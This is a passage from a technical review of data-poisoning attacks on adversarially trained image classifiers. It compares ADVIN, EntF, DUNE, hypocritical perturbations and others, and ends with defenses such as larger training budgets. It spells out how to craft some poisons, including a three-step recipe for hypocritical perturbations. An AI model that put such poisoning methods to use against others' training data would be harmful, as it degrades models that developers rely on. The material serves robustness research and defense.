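Training appears to go well, with robust accuracy above 95% on the poisoned training images, compared with about 70% for a network trained on unpoisoned images. If the poisoner and adversarial training had equal budgets, and PGD had found the worst perturbations, the covering argument would guarantee at least 95% clean accuracy on the original training images. But the poisoner can change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, and adversarial training covers changes of only up to 8, so the original image usually lies outside the range covered in training.

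Part of ADVIN's effect comes from its budget, since error-minimising noise of the same size also lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points and removes most of the robust accuracy. ADVIN lowers clean accuracy by another 17 points, which better measures what its design adds. The damage to clean accuracy also shrinks quickly as the training budget approaches the poison's budget. With ADVIN, clean accuracy is 22.2% at a training budget of 4/255 but 67.4% at 16/255, compared with 67.9% when training on unpoisoned images.

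ADVIN also requires the attacker to control nearly the whole training set. With 80% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy was 80.6%, higher than the 74.0% from training on only the clean 20%.

### Entangled features

A poison can do damage even when the covering argument applies, as Wen, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023). With both budgets at 8/255, their method, EntF, lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31 points. They equate this to discarding 83% of the training data.

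EntF makes different classes share features. It uses a reference network to turn each image into a list of features, then averages the lists for each class to find the class's centre. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the next step. EntF-push moves each image's features away from the centre of its own class, while EntF-pull moves them towards the centre of the nearest other class. Some cat images then have features like those of dogs, and vice versa, so the features that should separate the classes become less useful. Because the reference network is adversarially trained, these are features that a robust network would rely on.

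ADVIN and EntF both use robust features because almost nothing else affects adversarial training. ADVIN uses them to give the network a clear false rule that it can learn almost perfectly. This takes a large change, because robust features are by definition hard to alter. A change of 8 levels can shift them only slightly, as in Goh's example of leaked robust features. EntF needs only these slight shifts, which it uses to blur the true differences between classes.

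The covering argument still bounds the clean loss by the adversarial loss under EntF, but the bound is less useful because EntF makes the adversarial loss harder to reduce. A sufficiently flexible network could still fit every poisoned training image robustly. Yang and colleagues measured a 54-level gap between CIFAR-10 classes, which the poison can shrink to 38 levels at most, and a training attack could close only 16 of those. However, such a fit might depend on memorising individual images and need not carry over to new ones.

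ADVIN lowered clean accuracy by 29 points and EntF by 13, but we can't tell from these results which design is stronger. ADVIN's poison budget was four times EntF's, with the same training budget, and the covering argument applies only to the EntF experiment. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budgets and the same network.

Wen and colleagues call their result seven times better than existing methods, which implies that the best earlier poison lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Other experiments suggest a smaller lead, although EntF's figure is still the largest. Adversarial noise lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points at equal budgets in the tests by Tao and colleagues, and SEP lowered it by about 8 in Liu and colleagues' figures.

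### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent poisons that stay within 8 levels have not changed this picture much. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. They estimate it from how often images with similar features have different labels, then use gradients to alter the images, which raised the estimate on CIFAR-10 from 5.7% to 24.5%. As with EntF, the classes end up overlapping in a network's features.

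Standard training on these images gave 28.1% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 74.5%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe the second figure as a drop of 21.5 points, but that seems to be measured from standard training on clean images. Adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on clean images gives 80.6% to 85.1% in the other experiments here, so the poison itself probably lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The proof behind the word "provably" shows only that the optimisation can't lower the estimated Bayes error of the poisoned data. It doesn't bound a network's accuracy on clean images.

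When half of the training images were poisoned with this method, standard training reached only 69.7% accuracy, well below the 91.2% it reached on the clean half alone. This is unusual, because most other poisons merely fail to improve accuracy when mixed with clean images.

The linear poison of Liu and colleagues has less effect under adversarial training. At a training budget of 8/255, clean accuracy is 79.3%, 1.3 points below the result for unpoisoned images.

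Poisons that exceed the 8-level limit lower clean accuracy much further. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 poisons against adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and their own, DUNE, left a ResNet-18 with the lowest clean accuracy, 25.0%. DUNE adds noise of up to 8 levels that pushes each image towards a fixed wrong class. It also shifts the red, green and blue values of every image in a class by three fixed amounts, giving each class its own slight tint.

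The tint causes most of the drop in clean accuracy. In a separate test, adversarial training reached 78.9% clean accuracy with the noise alone and 42.5% with the tint alone. The tint is restricted by measures of visual similarity, not by the 8-level limit, and one of those measures adds no penalty until the typical change reaches about 25 levels. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels can't undo a shift of that size, so DUNE's success is compatible with the covering argument.

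Two other poisons in the same comparison also avoid the limit. One-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image by any amount, and left clean accuracy at 40.3%. CUDA blurs the images of each class with a different filter, and left it at 49.3%. According to Liu and colleagues, CUDA changes the average pixel value by about 22 levels. When they limited its changes to 8 levels, even standard training reached 87.5%, compared with 24.7% at full strength.

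Some of the other scores are harder to interpret. A stabilised version of error-minimising noise held a ResNet-18 to 32.4%, but a VGG-19 reached 65.0% on the same data. REM's 59.1% lies between Liu and colleagues' results at training budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the defence with its default settings and don't give a training budget next to the scores, so the comparison doesn't show which of these poisons would still work at matched budgets.

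A developer who cares only about clean accuracy may have an option that needs less compute than adversarial training. Liu and colleagues applied standard training to poisoned images after heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy was between 74.6% and 83.4% for eight poisons, about the same as with adversarial training at 8/255. Converting the images to greyscale raised clean accuracy on error-minimising noise from 24.8% to 89.2%, better than adversarial training at any of the four budgets. Greyscale conversion did not help against adversarial noise, where accuracy stayed at 19%.

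### Backdoors

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes a network easier or harder to backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images, usually with a wrong label, so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Adversarial training could make this easier because a bold patch is a robust feature, the kind that adversarially trained networks rely on. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) nevertheless concludes that adversarial training can defend against backdoors. The covering argument doesn't settle the matter, because it requires correct labels and changes within the training budget, and a backdoor attack can break both conditions. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports successful defences against a variety of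 poisoning attacks, but it adapts adversarial training to resist poisoned data, so its results are weak evidence about the ordinary version. Ordinary adversarial training seems more likely to help against faint triggers, which its perturbations can disrupt, than against conspicuous ones.

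## Poisons that raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy

Adversarial training keeps clean accuracy high under most poisons that stay within its training budget. But Tao and colleagues noticed that the designers of several of those poisons had never measured robust accuracy, which adversarial training is meant to improve. They built a stability attack, a poison aimed at robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered robust accuracy by nearly 12 points and raised clean accuracy by 6, so a developer who checked only ordinary test images would think the poisoned data had produced a better model.

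The poison is a hypocritical perturbation, a small change to each training image that makes its correct label easier to predict. The covering argument does not guarantee robust accuracy against this poison. Suppose a pixel's red value is 128 and the poisoner raises it to 136. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels covers every value from 128 to 144, including the clean value. But at test time an attacker can lower 128 to 120, which is outside that range.

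### Shifting features away from the label or towards it

Tao and colleagues explain the attack with their normally distributed version of Tsipras and colleagues' model. The strong feature x₁ has mean y, each of the d weak features has mean ηy, and all features have standard deviation σ. For example, let d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and σ = 0.6, and let the poison, training and test budgets all be 0.06.

On unpoisoned data, adversarial training in effect subtracts the training budget from each feature's mean. That leaves 0.94 for x₁ and nothing for the weak features, so the best linear classifier uses only x₁. Its clean accuracy is the probability that a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6 is positive, which is 95.2%. An attack lowers the mean to 0.94 and the accuracy to 94.1%.

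Standard training would instead produce a classifier with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.03 on each weak feature. On unaltered inputs, its score averages 1 + 10,000 × 0.03² = 10 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it is almost never wrong. An attack that changes each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 lowers the average score to about −8, which makes the classifier almost always wrong.

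Suppose a poisoner shifts every feature by 0.06 away from the label. The means become 0.94 and −0.03. The weak features now point to the wrong class, but only by 0.03, which is less than the training budget, so adversarial training still discards them. Tao and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this kind of poison is harmless to adversarial training when the poison and training budgets both equal ε, and ε is at least η/2 and less than 1/2. Both limits come from comparing the shifted means, 1 − ε for x₁ and η − ε for the weak features, with the training budget ε. If ε were below η/2, the weak features' mean would still exceed the budget, and training would keep them. If ε were 1/2 or more, x₁'s mean would no longer exceed the budget, and training would discard x₁ too.

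Their second theorem covers a poisoner who shifts every feature towards the label instead. The means become 1.06 and 0.09, and subtracting the training budget leaves 1 and 0.03, the means of the unpoisoned data. Adversarial training on the poisoned data is therefore equivalent to standard training on clean data and produces the same accurate but fragile classifier. The test inputs are not poisoned, so their weak features still have a mean of only 0.03, and an attacker can reverse them.

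| Training data | Means (x₁, weak) | Means after subtracting the budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 1, 0.03 | 0.94, none | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Shifted away from the label | 0.94, −0.03 | 0.88, none | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Shifted towards the label | 1.06, 0.09 | 1, 0.03 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

A weaker poison would also work. With a poison budget of 0.04, each of the 10,000 weak features keeps a mean of 0.01 after the subtraction, which is enough for robust accuracy to still fall below 1%. With a budget under 0.03, none of the weak features survive and the poison has no effect. Photographs presumably contain features of many strengths, so a poison would preserve some and not others. The theorems also concern only the best linear classifier, so they can't be used to predict how much robustness a neural network would lose.

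### Making the perturbations for photographs

In the Gaussian model, the poisoner can work out the best perturbation with a formula. If the poisoner has the accurate classifier and wants to lower a standard loss on the correct label, the best permitted change is to move every feature the full distance towards the label. For photographs, Tao and colleagues approximate this in three steps:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-18, the crafting model, for ten passes through the data with a training budget of only 2/255.
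2. Run PGD in reverse on each training image, changing each number by up to 8 levels in whichever direction lowers the crafting model's loss.
3. Release the altered images with their correct labels.

Error-minimising noise also lowers the loss on the correct label, yet it left the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks unchanged. The main difference from Tao and colleagues' poison is the crafting model. They chose a slightly robust one because the accurate classifier in their Gaussian model is also slightly robust, withstanding perturbations too small to reverse the weak features. When they varied the crafting model's training budget, 2/255 lowered robust accuracy the most. This is probably because a crafting model with no robustness relies on features so fragile that adversarial training removes them even after the poisoner has strengthened them, while a very robust one relies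 on features that are safe to use anyway.

### Results on photographs

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD on unpoisoned and poisoned CIFAR-10. The poison, training and test budgets were all 8/255, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| Test | Unpoisoned training data | Hypocritical perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.17% | 88.07% |
| FGSM | 56.63% | 47.93% |
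| PGD, 20 steps | 50.63% | 37.61% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 50.35% | 36.96% |
| AutoAttack | 46.99% | 35.44% |

The AutoAttack results varied by less than a point between runs, so the 11.6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Natural error fell from 17.8% to 11.9%, while boundary error (correct answers that an attack overturns) rose from 35.2% to 52.6%.

Adversarial training had lowered this network's clean accuracy by about 12 points, and the poison restored half of those points. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain to greater reliance on non-robust features. If they are right, these features provide accuracy that the adversarially trained network was not getting from robust ones.

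A developer could make a similar exchange deliberately by training on clean images with a smaller budget. Wang and colleagues, who designed ADVIN, measured this for ResNet-18, testing each network against 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training budget, unpoisoned data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 41.05% |
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 29.26% |

Halving the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 5.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 10.7. The hypocritical perturbations raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 13.0 under the same kind of attack. The poison therefore had roughly the same effect as training with a little less than half the usual budget, moving the network roughly along the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. This fits the Gaussian model, where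 the poison cancels the subtraction that adversarial training performs. The comparison is approximate because it combines results from two teams whose networks differed by 3 points of clean accuracy before any change.

The pattern also holds on other datasets. The table lists clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. The middle column gives results for adversarial noise from the same crafting model, which corresponds to shifting features away from the label.

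| Dataset | Unpoisoned | Adversarial noise | Hypocritical perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95% / 50.50% | 87.50% / 42.48% | 96.06% / 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% / 24.30% | 52.14% / 22.71% | 62.22% / 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% / 18.54% | 49.52% / 16.83% | 55.92% / 12.53% |

Hypocritical perturbations raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets. Adversarial noise lowered robust accuracy by 8 points on SVHN, so it was more harmful than the first theorem suggests. Hypocritical perturbations lowered it by nearly twice as much on that dataset.

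The poisoner doesn't need to know which network the developer will use. Tao and colleagues computed the perturbations on a ResNet-18 and then trained five other architectures on the poisoned images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 12 to 14 points for all five. The gain in clean accuracy varied more, from 3.3 points for a WideResNet-28-10 to 10.1 points for a VGG-16, which had the lowest clean accuracy before poisoning.

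Under standard training, the same images lowered clean accuracy from 94.23% to 75.92%, so a developer who tried both methods would see a warning sign that they would miss with adversarial training alone.

### Poisoning only part of the data

The effect fades as clean images replace poisoned ones. Tao and colleagues varied the share of clean images in CIFAR-10 and compared training on the mixture with training on the clean images alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

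| Share of clean images | Clean images alone | Clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.90% / 30.65% | 87.49% / 41.51% |
| 20% | 70.99% / 37.99% | 88.30% / 43.66% |
| 40% | 77.11% / 44.95% | 86.46% / 46.98% |
| 60% | 80.33% / 47.17% | 85.29% / 49.20% |
| 80% | 81.60% / 49.78% | 82.72% / 50.56% |

Robust accuracy was 50.63% with no poisoned images. Poisoning a fifth of the dataset therefore made almost no difference to it, and poisoning two fifths lowered it by only 1.4 points while raising clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Some developers might welcome that tradeoff. To do serious damage, an attacker has to control most of the training set, as with the poisons that lower clean accuracy.

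At every proportion of poisoned images, training on the mixture gave higher clean and robust accuracy than training on the clean images alone, so discarding the poisoned images would not have helped. The network still learns something about robust classification from the poisoned images, but less than it would have from the unaltered versions.

### A poison whose effect went unmeasured

REM, the robust version of error-minimising noise, is also a stability attack. Its designers wanted to lower clean accuracy and did not report robust accuracy. REM appears to fail at lowering clean accuracy once the training budget matches the poison's. Tao and colleagues ran the original code and measured both accuracies with all budgets at 8/255. They also improved their own method by averaging over random alterations of each image when computing the perturbation, as REM does.

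| Training data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time to make the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 82.17% | 46.99% | none |
| REM | 85.63% | 33.09% | 22.5 hours |
| Hypocritical, improved | 87.60% | 32.79% | 36 minutes |

REM lowered robust accuracy by about 14 points. Tao and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.3 points more, but that difference is within the variation between runs, and REM did slightly more damage under two of the other attacks. These results don't support their claim that the method is reliably more effective, though its saving in time is much clearer.

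The improved perturbations raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points, slightly less than the first version did, but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by 15.7 points instead of 13.0. Judging by the effect of smaller training budgets, a few of those 15.7 points come from the network moving inside the trade-off curve rather than along it.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes a traditional consensus that a poison can hardly harm an adversarially trained model if the training budget is at least as large as the poison's, and credits EntF with challenging it. The results for REM and hypocritical perturbations suggest that this consensus depended partly on which accuracy people measured, since both poisons leave clean accuracy intact but remove a quarter or more of the robust accuracy.

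Direct replications since 2024 are hard to find. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reproduces the rise in clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, a network trained on REM-poisoned CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 85.93%, compared with 84.19% for one trained on unpoisoned images. But that comparison includes only clean accuracy, as do the adversarial-training results that Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 for their own poison. The evidence for the drop in robust accuracy therefore still seems to come mainly from Tao and colleagues' own experiments.

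### Lower robustness under standard training

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) pursued a similar goal against developers who use standard training. Networks trained this way have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 to begin with, so the poison has to make them vulnerable to even smaller changes. It does this by sharply increasing the curvature of the loss around each training image, so a small change to the image can raise the loss a great deal.

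The program alternates between two steps. First it trains a source network on both the clean and the poisoned images. Then it adjusts each perturbation to make

L(θ, x + p, y) − Q

as small as possible, where Q is the sum of the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image's numbers. A low L keeps the poisoned image easy to classify, and a high Q means strong curvature. Computing all the second derivatives took about 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues used an approximation that takes about 0.008 seconds. The poison budget was only 3/255.

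On TinyImageNet, a poisoned ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 72%, but the smallest perturbation that fooled it shrank from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size, as measured by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the poison also lowered clean accuracy. A VGG-16's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, and its accuracy under a mild PGD attack fell from 71% to 21%. Gaussian noise also harmed the poisoned network more, lowering its accuracy to 45%, compared with 80% for the normal network.

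He et al. describe the poisoned models as behaving normally on clean images, but their results support this only on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points in their CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments and never rose. Deferred poisoning therefore lowers robustness without raising accuracy, and sometimes lowers both. This suggests that a poison can make a network more fragile without giving it any useful fragile features.

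### Does a poison need robust features?

The ADVIN paper argues that a poison must contain robust features to defeat adversarial training. Tao and colleagues seem to show otherwise, since their attack works by strengthening non-robust features. They also note that it succeeds with a smaller poison budget than ADVIN's.

The two findings are compatible if a feature can be robust in one dataset and non-robust in another. In the worked example, a weak feature has a mean of 0.03 on unpoisoned data, and an attack of 0.06 reverses it, so it is non-robust. In the poisoned training set, its mean is 0.09, and the same attack leaves 0.03 in the right direction. The feature is then robustly useful by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial training keeps it. At test time, its mean is 0.03 again and an attacker can reverse it. Adversarial training would then learn only features that are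 robust in the training set, as the designers of ADVIN claim, but those features could be non-robust in ordinary images, as Tao and colleagues claim.

This reading is an inference from the theory and has not been tested directly on photographs, but some experiments fit it. In the ADVIN experiments, error-minimising noise with a budget of 32/255 lowered robust accuracy to 13%, even though the network used to generate the noise had standard training. With a budget that large, a poisoner could make even very fragile features strong enough to survive training. At 8/255, the same kind of noise had no effect on robust accuracy, and Tao and colleagues needed a slightly robust model to craft their poison.

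*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) also found that the choice of crafting model matters. The researchers altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images to make an adversarially trained network mislabel one chosen test image. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials on ResNet-18 when the crafting model was adversarially trained. An earlier method that uses a standard crafting model never succeeded. The poison budget was 16/255 and the training budget only 2/255, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with equal budgets.

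The attack's success also depended on how long the developer trained the network. One poisoned dataset had no effect after 40 passes through the data but worked every time after 80, when the network had begun to overfit and its robust accuracy on test images was falling. The attack barely changed the network's overall clean and robust accuracy, so the developer would not have detected it from either figure.

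Zhang, Song and colleagues also argue that a poisoner needs a larger budget than the developer's to make the network mislabel the unaltered target, while any poison budget might affect how the network labels attacked versions of it. Hypocritical perturbations exploit this difference across the whole test set.

### Injected patterns that make single-step training collapse

Strengthened features can do even more damage when a developer trains against the single-step FGSM instead of PGD. FGSM training is much faster, but it sometimes fails suddenly. The network becomes robust at first, then loses all its robustness within a few updates, while its clean accuracy and its accuracy against FGSM rise. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

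Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this collapse deliberately by adding a pattern to every image:

x̃ = x + β·v(y).

Here v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each class, and β is its strength. They used FGSM to train a PreActResNet-18 on these images. At training budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, ordinary CIFAR-10 images don't cause a collapse, but the altered images could, depending on β:

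- When the pattern was much weaker than the training budget, the network ignored it and became about as robust as usual.
- When the pattern was much stronger than the budget, no attack could hide it. The network used it to classify the images both accurately and robustly.
- When the pattern was about as strong as the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero.

To see what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues set the pattern strength to 8/255 and the training budget to 6/255, then tested the networks on images with the right pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern. A network with standard training relied only on the pattern and did no better than chance without it. A network trained against PGD used both the pattern and the visible content. The FGSM network also used both at first, but at about the eighth pass through the data it collapsed and relied only on the pattern.

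They attribute the collapse to the shape of the loss around each image. An attack of 6 levels leaves only 2 levels of the pattern, and ordinary image content can partly imitate or cancel what remains. A robust network therefore has to combine the pattern with the visible content, and learning to do so increases the curvature of its loss. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it stops finding harmful perturbations once the curvature is high enough. Training then no longer penalises the network for relying on the easy pattern. PGD can follow the curve because it takes several smaller steps. By the end of training, the FGSM network's loss had about 100 times the curvature of the PGD network's.

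A further experiment supports this account. The team removed everything in each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two sources of information. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of pattern strength and budget they tried caused a collapse.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reported that the collapsed network had high clean accuracy on test images that contained the pattern, but its clean accuracy fell on ordinary images because it had stopped using their content. A stability attack, by contrast, has to work on ordinary test images. Hypocritical perturbations do so even against PGD training, which did not collapse in these experiments.

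Ordinary CIFAR-10 images can cause the same kind of collapse at a training budget of 8/255, where it does resemble an extreme trade-off. The FGSM network had 85.6% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while a PGD network had 80.9% and 50.6%. Removing fine detail from the training images prevented the collapse, and FGSM training then gave 81.1% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. The filtered images, like the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues, made the network more robust. Filtering didn't prevent the collapse at a budget of 16/255, so fine detail can't be the only cause.

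### Poisoning training for certified robustness

Some developers want a guarantee that no small perturbation can change a classifier's answer, instead of relying on the failure of known attacks. Randomised smoothing provides one by classifying many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and taking the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up a share p₂, no change with an ℓ2 length below

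(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, this certified radius is about 0.32. In practice, the program estimates the shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed a poison to shrink the certified radius for one class. They searched for small changes to that class's training images that would minimise its average radius after training. On CIFAR-10 they targeted ships, with a poison budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. They tested three ways of training the underlying network: adding random noise to the images, maximising the certified radius directly (MACER), and a form of adversarial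 training for smoothed classifiers (SmoothAdv). The table shows results for ships with σ = 0.25, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Average radius, unpoisoned | Average radius, poisoned | Certified accuracy, unpoisoned | Certified accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

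Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius above zero. It fell in every case, so the poison did not simply trade robustness for accuracy. The average radius counts each misclassified image as zero, so part of its decline comes from new mistakes. But the ships that the network still classifies correctly also lost some protection. Their average radius, found by dividing the overall average by certified accuracy, fell from about 0.61 to 0.22 with random-noise training and by about a quarter with MACER and SmoothAdv.

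Mehra and colleagues analysed a simple case that resembles a hypocritical perturbation, in which each input is a single number and the classifier is a straight line fitted by least squares. With classes of equal size, the boundary lies halfway between their averages. Suppose the averages are −1 and +1, and the poisoner can shift each negative training example by 0.4. The poisoner's best choice is to move them away from the positive class, to an average of −1.4, which makes their label easier to predict. The boundary then moves from 0 to −0.2. The negative test examples have not moved, so on average they are 0.2 closer to the boundary and have a smaller certified radius.

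In this example, the boundary moves away from the positive class, which gains the robustness that the negative class loses. Targeting a single class can therefore redistribute robustness between classes, whereas Tao and colleagues' attack lowers robust accuracy over the whole test set. For neural networks, Mehra and colleagues confirmed only that the boundary moved closer to the target class. With random-noise training, the average ℓ2 perturbation that PGD needed to make the smoothed classifier mislabel an image of a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

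## What it takes to restore robustness on poisoned data

A developer whose training images contain hypocritical perturbations can recover the lost robust accuracy by using a larger perturbation budget in training than in testing. Tao and colleagues restored it to its usual level on CIFAR-10 by raising the training budget from 8/255 to 14/255, but clean accuracy fell by 8 points. The problem may be harder to notice than to fix, because the poisoned network is more accurate than a normal one on ordinary test images.

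### How large the training budget has to be

In the Gaussian model, the poisoner strengthens every feature by ε, so a training budget of ε only cancels the poison. Removing a weak feature takes a further η, its strength in the clean data. Tao and colleagues prove that the trained classifier relies only on the strong feature x₁ when the budget is ε + η, and that it keeps some weight on every weak feature if the budget is any smaller.

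With the earlier numbers (10,000 weak features, η = 0.03, and poison and test budgets of 0.06), the necessary training budget is 0.09. The table shows the best linear classifier on the poisoned data for each of several training budgets.

| Training budget | Weight on x₁ | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.03 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
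| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.085 | 0.975 | 0.005 | nearly 100% | 19% |
| 0.088 | 0.972 | 0.002 | 99.6% | 70% |
| 0.09 | 0.97 | 0 | 95.2% | 94.1% |

Even a budget of 0.088 gives up 24 points of robust accuracy, because 10,000 tiny weights add up.

If the weak features differ in strength, the necessary training budget depends on the strongest one that the test-time attacker can reverse. An attacker with budget ε can reverse any feature whose mean is below ε. The strongest feature that training has to remove therefore has a mean η just under ε, so the necessary budget, ε + η, approaches 2ε.

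Tao and colleagues also prove that 2ε suffices for any data and any poison within a budget of ε:

1. The poisoner moves a clean image x to x + p, changing no number by more than ε.
2. At test time, an attacker can move x to x + δ, also changing no number by more than ε.
3. The difference between x + δ and the poisoned image is δ − p, which is at most 2ε in any number. Training with a budget of 2ε therefore covers every image that the attacker can make from x.
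4. The highest loss within 2ε of the poisoned image is at least as high as the highest loss within ε of the clean one. The same holds for the averages over all images.

Suppose the poisoner raises a red value from 128 to 136. Training with a budget of 16 levels covers 120 to 152, which includes the test-time attacker's whole range of 120 to 136. If the poison and test budgets differ, the training budget must equal their sum, by the same reasoning. With a test budget of zero, this reduces to the covering argument for clean accuracy.

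The adversarial loss on the poisoned images is an upper bound on the adversarial loss on the clean ones, but the bound is useful only if training makes it small. If a network withstands 16-level attacks on half of the poisoned training images, the theorem guarantees only that it withstands 8-level attacks on at least half of the clean versions. The guarantee doesn't extend to new images.

On some datasets, the bound can't reach zero. The closest SVHN training images with different labels are only about 24 levels apart, so an attacker who can change both by 16 levels can make them identical. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes remain at least 38 levels apart after poisoning. Changing both images by 16 levels would close only 32 of those, so a perfect fit to the poisoned training set is still possible.

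### Repairs on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues searched for the best training budget between 8/255 and 16/255. They found it was 12/255 for TRADES and 14/255 for both PGD training and MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

They also tried keeping the budget at 8/255 and altering the poisoned images during training. They added random noise, blurred the images (Gaussian smoothing), blanked out a random square (Cutout), or applied transformations such as rotations and colour changes (AutoAugment). All the networks were ResNet-18s, and each figure is the average of three runs.

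| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, PGD training at 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| with random noise | 87.62% | 38.35% | 36.25% |
| with Gaussian smoothing | 83.95% | 42.80% | 40.07% |
| with Cutout | 88.26% | 39.77% | 37.61% |
| with AutoAugment | 86.24% | 40.19% | 35.07% |
| Poisoned data, PGD training at 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |
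| Poisoned data, TRADES at 12/255 | 79.63% | 51.77% | 47.83% |
| Poisoned data, MART at 14/255 | 77.29% | 53.82% | 47.67% |
| Unpoisoned data, PGD training at 8/255 | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |

Raising the budget to 14/255 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 13.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 8.1 points. The resulting network performs similarly to one trained on unpoisoned data, with 2.2 points less clean accuracy and 1.6 points more robust accuracy. The poisoned images evidently still contain the information needed to train a robust network.

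TRADES and MART come within a percentage point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the three, MART has the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy.

Altering the images helped less. Blurring recovered about a third as much robust accuracy as the larger budget and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. Cutout recovered 2 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The gain from random noise was about the size of the variation between runs. AutoAugment seemed to help under PGD but not under AutoAttack. Developers who have some clean images may do better to include them. In the mixing experiment, making a tenth of the dataset clean raised accuracy under 20-step PGD almost as much as blurring did and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point.

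The larger training budget added 15.3 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD, or about 2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. In the ADVIN paper, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 on unpoisoned data gave about the same ratio.

A rough calculation also suggests why the best budgets were below 16/255. The poisoned network resembled one trained on clean data with a budget of a little under 4/255, so the poison seems to have cancelled slightly more than 4 of the 8 levels. Adding those to the original 8 gives 12 or 13 levels, close to the best budgets found in the search.

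Restoring robust accuracy on poisoned data takes a much larger training budget than restoring clean accuracy. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), REM and a similar poison, SEM, lower clean accuracy effectively only when the training budget is less than half the poison budget. Against hypocritical perturbations, the best training budgets for robust accuracy were 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget.

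A developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned can't safely use a large budget as a precaution. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 20 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable budget takes time because each candidate requires another training run, and that large budgets may require more data. They suggest adding methods that ease the ordinary trade-off, such as robust self-training, but leave this to future work.

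### Why the damage is easy to miss

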